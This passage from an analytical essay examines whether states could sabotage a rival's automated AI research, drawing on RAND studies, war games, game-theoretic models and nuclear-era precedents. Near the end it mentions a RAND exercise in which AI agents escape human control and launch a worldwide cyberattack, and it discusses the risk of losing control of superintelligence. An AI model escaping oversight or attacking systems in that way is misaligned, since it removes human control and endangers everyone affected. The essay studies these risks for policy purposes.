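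The result holds only if the disruption pauses the leader's work. If it destroys work instead, the leader's research speed matters. A laboratory that lost six months of research results could redo them in about three weeks if automation had since made it eight times as fast. Replacing a ruined building would still take about as long as before, unless AI also sped up construction.

The model also assumes that both sides follow the same path. In the earlier example of a rival with a tenth as many chips, after one year the rival still needed two years and two months to reach the leader's level. A six-month halt would reduce that lag to one year and eight months, but it would start to grow again as soon as the leader resumed, and would return to two years and two months within three months. To keep the lag from growing, the rival would have to keep the leader idle about two thirds of the time.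 Because China is short of chips, a single disruption would therefore help it much less than the simple model implies.

If the leader retaliated and each side halted the other for the same number of months, the time lead would not change.

### What would close the window

Since speed alone doesn't make a later halt less useful, the strict argument depends on some other reason for the opportunity to disappear. The most serious is that the leader might reach a dangerous capability before the rival acts, when a halt could no longer prevent it. Faster progress brings that point closer, and the rival can't know in advance when the leader will reach it. However, the leader would still need time to turn the capability into a usable weapon. This might give the rival a few more weeks or months, if it knew that it had to act in that time.

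The leader could also become better at defending itself. Fist and colleagues think AI might keep cyberdefence ahead of attack, because developers can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A leader that kept its best models private would have this advantage. The rival could therefore lose its chance to interfere quietly through computer networks within months of automation, or even before it. Protecting data centres from physical attack would take much longer, since it would mean building them underground. The rival would probably lose its quietest options first and be left with those most likely to start a war.

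A third possibility is that the leader escapes disruption because automated research gets more work out of each chip. In the r = 1.5 example, the leader's AI is 54 times as efficient after nine months. If the leader then lost nine tenths of its chips, it could still run five times as many artificial researchers as on the first day. The same loss on the first day would have left it with a tenth of them. A small project is also easier to hide. But research needs chips for experiments too, and those would be just as scarce after the loss. The study that Tadepalli cites also found that most past gains in efficiency depended on large scale, so such gains might not survive a move to a small, hidden site. This way of escaping disruption looks likely after a year or two of very fast progress and doubtful in the first few months.

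Finally, the leader can store copies of its trained models and the methods behind them wherever it likes, since they are computer files. Abecassis points out that developers whose training run suffers interference can go back to the last good version. Rivals therefore have little chance of destroying a laboratory's knowledge even now, before research is automated. Automation would make the copies more valuable. Today a laboratory that loses its main site needs its staff as well as its files to carry on, but an automated laboratory's files would include its researchers, which could resume work in any friendly country with enough chips.

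None of these changes has to happen on the day AI takes over the research. They favour acting before some later date, which the rival would have to guess. The exception is covert action, which could stop being available so early that a rival with no other means might have to act before the research is automated or not at all.

### How much disruption slows a project

There is little evidence on delays, and most of it suggests they would be short. Abecassis discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Although it is the best-known case of one state using software to wreck another's equipment, it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis expects an attack on AI hardware to be similarly limited, because a developer's chips may be of several types, in different places and under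 different operators.

If an AI project lost 11 per cent of its chips and slowed down in proportion, it would lose less than six weeks of work over a year. If the leader's stock of chips was growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, the loss would return it to the number it had about five weeks earlier. The comparison is limited because centrifuges and AI chips fail in different ways, and because a state willing to attack openly could do far more damage than one trying to stay hidden.

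The largest delays that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would come from blocking the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. The leader would keep the chips it had, so a blockade would slow it without halting it. If half of today's progress comes from adding computing power, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a complete blockade would cut the leader's pace by about half. Once automation had made software progress eight times as fast, new chips would account for only a ninth of total progress, so the same blockade would slow the leader by 11 per cent. On these figures, a blockade would slow the leader much more before automation than after it, though the difference would be smaller if a shortage of chips for experiments also held back software progress. A blockade would probably hurt the rival as well if both countries depended on the same factories.

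War games also suggest that sabotage would slow AI projects without stopping them. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides slowed down but continued. Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. Abecassis notes that the sample is small, and a game's result depends on what its designers think sabotage can do. The games are therefore better evidence of how informed people expect a conflict to go than of what would happen.

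A more recent estimate concerns a real but voluntary pause. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Parekh puts the delay at at least six weeks, from November to January. Researchers at the AI Futures Project put this delay into their model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the researchers think this is slightly too low. On that estimate, a 42-day pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only about 5 per cent of its length.

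The estimate assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the pause. Its staff and their AI assistants keep looking for better algorithms, so training starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. Anthropic can also keep using its existing models for research while their successor is delayed.

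Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next. Lifland estimates that if this rule lasted throughout the acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation of research by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five. That forecast generously assumes that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

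Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how long a waiting period for each new model would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They consider this disappointing, and explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But these delays are more than twice the length of the wait, while the training pause causes a delay of only a small fraction of its length. The wait has a larger effect relative to its length because it slows the feedback loop with every new model, while the pause happens only once. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies, but a foreign saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly against a developer that learned from each attempt.

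The figure of two to three days is not an estimate of an attack's effect, because Anthropic chose what to stop and when, and kept its staff, chips and current models. An attack could come at the worst moment, destroy hardware that takes months to replace, and interrupt research as well as training. It might also push the leader to move to a protected site or ask its government for emergency access to more chips, which a company pausing voluntarily has no reason to do. To erase the seven-month lead that American models have held on average, China would need to stop American research for about seven months, or longer if the Americans kept their advantage in chips. Anthropic's pause suggests that holding up a single training run would cause a far shorter delay.

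## Whether governments would strike, and what the threat does to the race

A rival that noticed in time and could delay the leader would still have to decide to attack a nuclear-armed country. RAND researchers have studied that decision in the working paper by Burdette and Demelash and in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions examine three scenarios for a preventive attack and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

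### When an attack looks worth the risk

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that the study uses to explain the pressure to attack. The first is the shift in power that a government expects. The pressure is greater if AI seems likely to change the balance quickly and permanently, and smaller if AI spreads through economies and armed forces slowly enough for others to catch up. The second is how well an attack would work, which depends on whether AGI development relies on a few vulnerable data centres. The third is what the attacker could lose, which for the United States and China includes the risk of nuclear retaliation. Fourth, a government has more reason to attack if it thinks conflict with the other state is inevitable, or expects ruinous demands once that state is stronger.

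According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first state to develop it to keep its lead. Even then, they would have to believe that force could stop a rival from gaining these advantages without starting a general war that might ruin their own country anyway. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain the low estimate.

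A small model in the appendix to Patell and Guest's paper shows how the beliefs combine. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability p that the leader will abandon its promise of restraint once it has a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival would lose V by being subjugated and c by fighting a preventive war, it holds back only if p is at most c/V. If war is a tenth as bad as subjugation, for example, the rival will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of betrayal.

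The model takes for granted that the leader will gain the advantage and that a war would prevent it. If both are uncertain, the rival attacks only if

a × p × e > c/V

where a is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain a decisive advantage and e is the chance that the attack would prevent it. The table applies this to two kinds of attack, with invented numbers. It treats nuclear war and subjugation as equally bad and ignores all other costs, so c/V is simply the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war.

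| | Covert sabotage | Missile strikes | Missile strikes, by a government convinced of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader would otherwise gain a decisive advantage | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Leader would abuse it | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Attack would prevent it | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the attack averts subjugation | 2.5% | 7.5% | 26% |
| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | 1% | 20% | 20% |
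| Worth the risk? | Yes | No | Yes |

A government's beliefs about a rival's AI project can justify sabotage but not a missile strike, even though the strike would work better. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range of views on how likely preventive conflict is. At the low end they place *Six ways AI could cause the next big war*, an article in which Burdette, Mueller and colleagues (2025) consider such a war improbable. The two works may disagree partly because they address different kinds of attack. A government could well try to interfere quietly with a rival's laboratories without ever seriously considering an air raid on them.

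RAND's other main finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This may be because a state with AGI has seen what AGI can do, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. The leading state might also have better AI to help with the attack. In the argument for disruption, the state that is behind attacks the leader, but if RAND is right, the state that is behind has at least as much reason to fear an attack as the leader does. American policy writers have already raised the possibility of bombing the data centres behind a Chinese AGI if China made a surprise breakthrough.

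### Governments that thought time was running out

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 and expected to lose it. In 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953, but it came in August 1949. Some officials wanted to fight before the Soviet Union built up an arsenal. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to bring about peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC-68, the government's main strategy review that year, rejected preventive war, partly because its drafters doubted that atomic bombs alone would make the Soviet Union surrender. By early 1955 Eisenhower's official policy also ruled it out.

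The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided to let the test go ahead, and China carried it out the next month. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations.

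Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. It had an unusually clear deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was fuelled could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one.

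The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 also had disputed results. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made its remaining work harder to monitor. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

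In each of these cases, a stronger state was considering an attack to stop a weaker one from catching up. The countries that were actually attacked could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A Chinese strike on American laboratories would be an attack by the weaker state on a stronger one that could. The cases therefore fit RAND's finding about monopolies and suggest that an open attack on the leader is unlikely.

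These precedents are less reassuring about the most extreme case, in which a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would leave China defenceless, whereas a Chinese bomb would not have done that to the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain such an advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In that crisis, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead of the air strikes that his military chiefs recommended, so even a government willing to risk nuclear war looked for a less violent way to stop the threat.

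### How Beijing seems to see it

Chinese leaders have given little public sign that they think a window is closing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. It cites researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Delaney notes in the IAPS analysis that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. This fits the reports Mazarr relies on, which describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition.

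A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has no reason to risk a war over it. Delaney adds that if the doubters are wrong, American superintelligence could take China by surprise. China would then probably not attack in time, although a government that changed its mind late might also act more hastily and with less preparation.

Chinese military thinkers seem to take American AI companies seriously as instruments of state power. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's research on how they reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. If they still think this way, they may see a private laboratory's automated research as an American government project, whether or not Washington controls it. A White House promise of restraint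 might then not be enough to offset their alarm at the laboratory's behaviour.

This evidence is thin, and most of it comes from public statements. A government preparing to sabotage a rival would have good reason to sound unconcerned. But a deterrent works only if the country in the lead knows about it, so a secret Chinese willingness to attack would not slow American laboratories.

### Delaney's 25 per cent

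Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent for the MAIM forecast starts with this question of belief. It is the product of three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China would fear losing its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The first figure is that high partly because Delaney expects China's awareness of AI to grow as the technology's effects become more obvious.

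The multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent, though Delaney describes them as "largely independent". The second figure is the probability that China attacks given that it fears losing its power, and the third is the probability that the United States backs down given both of the other premises. Conditional probabilities like these can be multiplied however closely the events are connected, but someone might choose the figures without properly accounting for the connections.

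For instance, Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the American government would back down if attacked, and that China has some idea whether it would. China attacks 80 per cent of the time if the United States would back down and 30 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. It still attacks in 60 per cent of cases overall, but the United States now backs down after 80 per cent of the attacks, which raises the final estimate to 34 per cent. Conversely, if an attack so angered the American public that the chance of backing down fell to 50 per cent, the estimate would be 21 per cent.

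The second premise is harder to defend as Delaney defines it, because the 60 per cent is the probability that China both attacks and causes a six-month delay. Evidence from Stuxnet and war games suggests that success is far from certain. If China attacked 60 per cent of the time but caused a delay that long in only half of those cases, the overall estimate would fall to 13 per cent. But the estimate would rise if the definition also included the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States holds back because of a threat and China never has to attack.

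Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China disrupts American AI development for at least six months and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. This figure does not necessarily contradict RAND's low estimate, because Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions begins with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and many disputes over such acts would never become wars. Delaney also thinks that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. An open attack on data centres may be most likely during a war that began for another reason, because the attacker would already have suffered much of the political damage.

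### What players do in exercises

Exercises are another way to study how officials might react. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as senior advisers to an American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company told them that it had reached what it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

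The participants' recommendations depended mainly on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give the first state to reach it a lasting advantage more seriously considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. They also favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

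This supports RAND's theory that belief in a large and lasting advantage drives the pressure to attack. It also suggests that this belief weakens safeguards against mistakes, because officials who think they have very little time are reluctant to take time for the usual reviews. However, the participants had to judge technical claims about AI that they could not easily check, so an exaggerated claim from a company seeking public money could push a government towards confrontation. The participants wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give a durable advantage.

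In another game, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. When players used force before the final stage, it was mostly over Taiwan, and it sometimes disrupted the chip supply.

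A government might also retaliate against the wrong opponent. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants responded to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. They found that the international response depended on establishing who or what was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a leader can be deterred from starting a project even if it cannot identify the saboteur. But after a project has been damaged, the leader may blame China for damage that its own AI caused, or mistake Chinese sabotage for an accident and carry on.

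Exercises cannot show how often governments would attack. An article in War on the Rocks criticises war games presented as analytical for using few runs and inadequate controls, and warns that the players' backgrounds introduce biases that are hard to measure. Players also know that nobody will die if they choose to attack. RAND's six runs are better evidence about which beliefs matter to officials than about how many officials hold them. They also show only how Americans might respond to China, while the argument for disruption depends more on how China might respond to the United States.

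### What the threat does to the leader

A threat that is never carried out can still change how the leader behaves. MAIM's supporters expect the threat to slow the leader down, while Mazarr and other critics fear it will make the leader hurry. Who is right depends on whether slowing down would make the leader safer from attack.

Suppose the leader can develop superintelligence in six months by racing, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control, or in 12 months by working carefully, with a 5 per cent chance. The table shows the leader's chance of finishing with its AI under control. In this example, a successful attack ends the project, and the numbers are again invented.

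| | Race for 6 months | Work carefully for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 85% | 95% |
| A 5 per cent chance each month of a successful attack, whatever the leader does | 62% | 51% |
| The same chance of attack, but only if the leader races | 62% | 95% |

The leader is better off being careful if there is no threat of attack. If the rival might attack any advanced project, being careful doubles the time the project is exposed to attack, so the leader is better off racing. If the rival attacks only projects that race, being careful is better again, by a wider margin than with no threat. A threat therefore slows the leader only if it comes with a believable assurance that a careful project won't be attacked. The rival also has to be able to tell a careful project from a reckless one, which is difficult for outsiders watching automated research.

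The example leaves out the leader's fear that someone else will finish first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of two competing developers to argue that this fear can overwhelm even a very large risk of catastrophe. A simplified version shows the main step. Whoever deploys AGI first has a probability q of losing control, which costs both sides D. If the AI stays under control, the winner gets V and the loser gets S. Going first is then worth

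(1 − q)V − qD

and going second is worth

(1 − q)S − qD

The difference between going first and going second is (1 − q)(V − S). It doesn't depend on D, the size of the catastrophe, because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. A larger D therefore gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. With q = 0.2, V = 1, S = 0 and D = 10, going first is worth −1.2 and going second is worth −2. Both sides would prefer that nobody deployed AGI, which would be worth 0, but each would rather deploy it first than let the other do so. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

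The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything, that the danger is the same whoever wins, and that each side takes for granted that the other is racing. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, a large enough risk of losing control can make mutual restraint stable. An agreement may therefore be much easier to reach before either side believes the other has started its final push.

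In Tan's model as simplified here, a developer can only go first or second. A rival that could disable the leader's project would have another option, worth 0 in the example if it meant that nobody deployed AGI. That is better than either racing or losing, so the same assumptions that make restraint hard also make sabotage attractive. But if the rival then deployed its own AI, the sabotage would have changed the winner without removing the danger. The leader would have good reason to expect this and to resist.

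Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains. Liability would be hard to enforce against a superpower, especially after a catastrophe, but sharing the gains addresses the motive directly, because the advantage of going first disappears as S approaches V. Tan also warns that inspections could slow the race during development but cause instability near the end, when one side might rush to finish first. A MAIM regime would depend on inspections most at that stage.

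A leader that expects an attack can also protect its project. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends spreading AI development across hardened data centres, with enough spare capacity that no single site is essential. This makes an attack less tempting, but it also takes time and money, which could slow the leader even if it didn't intend to. Delaney suggests that the delay might let China catch up, and that sabotage, or even a false claim of it, could stop the United States from trusting its own models in military work.

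But a dispersed and hidden project is harder for outsiders to judge. If the rival can no longer tell whether the leader is being careful, the leader gains less safety from being careful and has more reason to race. Iraq's programme became larger and more secret after Osirak, and Iran gave inspectors less access after June 2025.

Fear can also make the state that is behind more reckless. Patell and Guest warn that a government afraid of American dominance might take greater risks in developing and using its own AI to keep up. A threat of sabotage does not prevent this if the government making the threat is the one taking those risks.

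Opponents of a race argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because the main reason to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, also gives a rival good reason to attack before the leader gets it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a related criticism of Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to stay ahead and then dictate safety rules to China. The plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it at an acceptable cost.

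The argument is a good reason to doubt that racing is safe, but the leading country could set it aside by betting that its rival will notice too late or be too afraid to act. Current evidence about Chinese thinking makes that bet look better than it is. The same paper observes that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also more likely to neglect the danger of losing control of it. That loss of control could destroy the leading country and everyone else even if it faced no serious threat from abroad.

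The leader may also not believe the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might think China was bluffing. Small acts of sabotage could show that China was serious, but they could also provoke the retaliation it hoped to avoid. Delaney thinks the United States would be much more willing to slow down if China accepted limits on its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while racing to advance its own, the United States would probably escalate.
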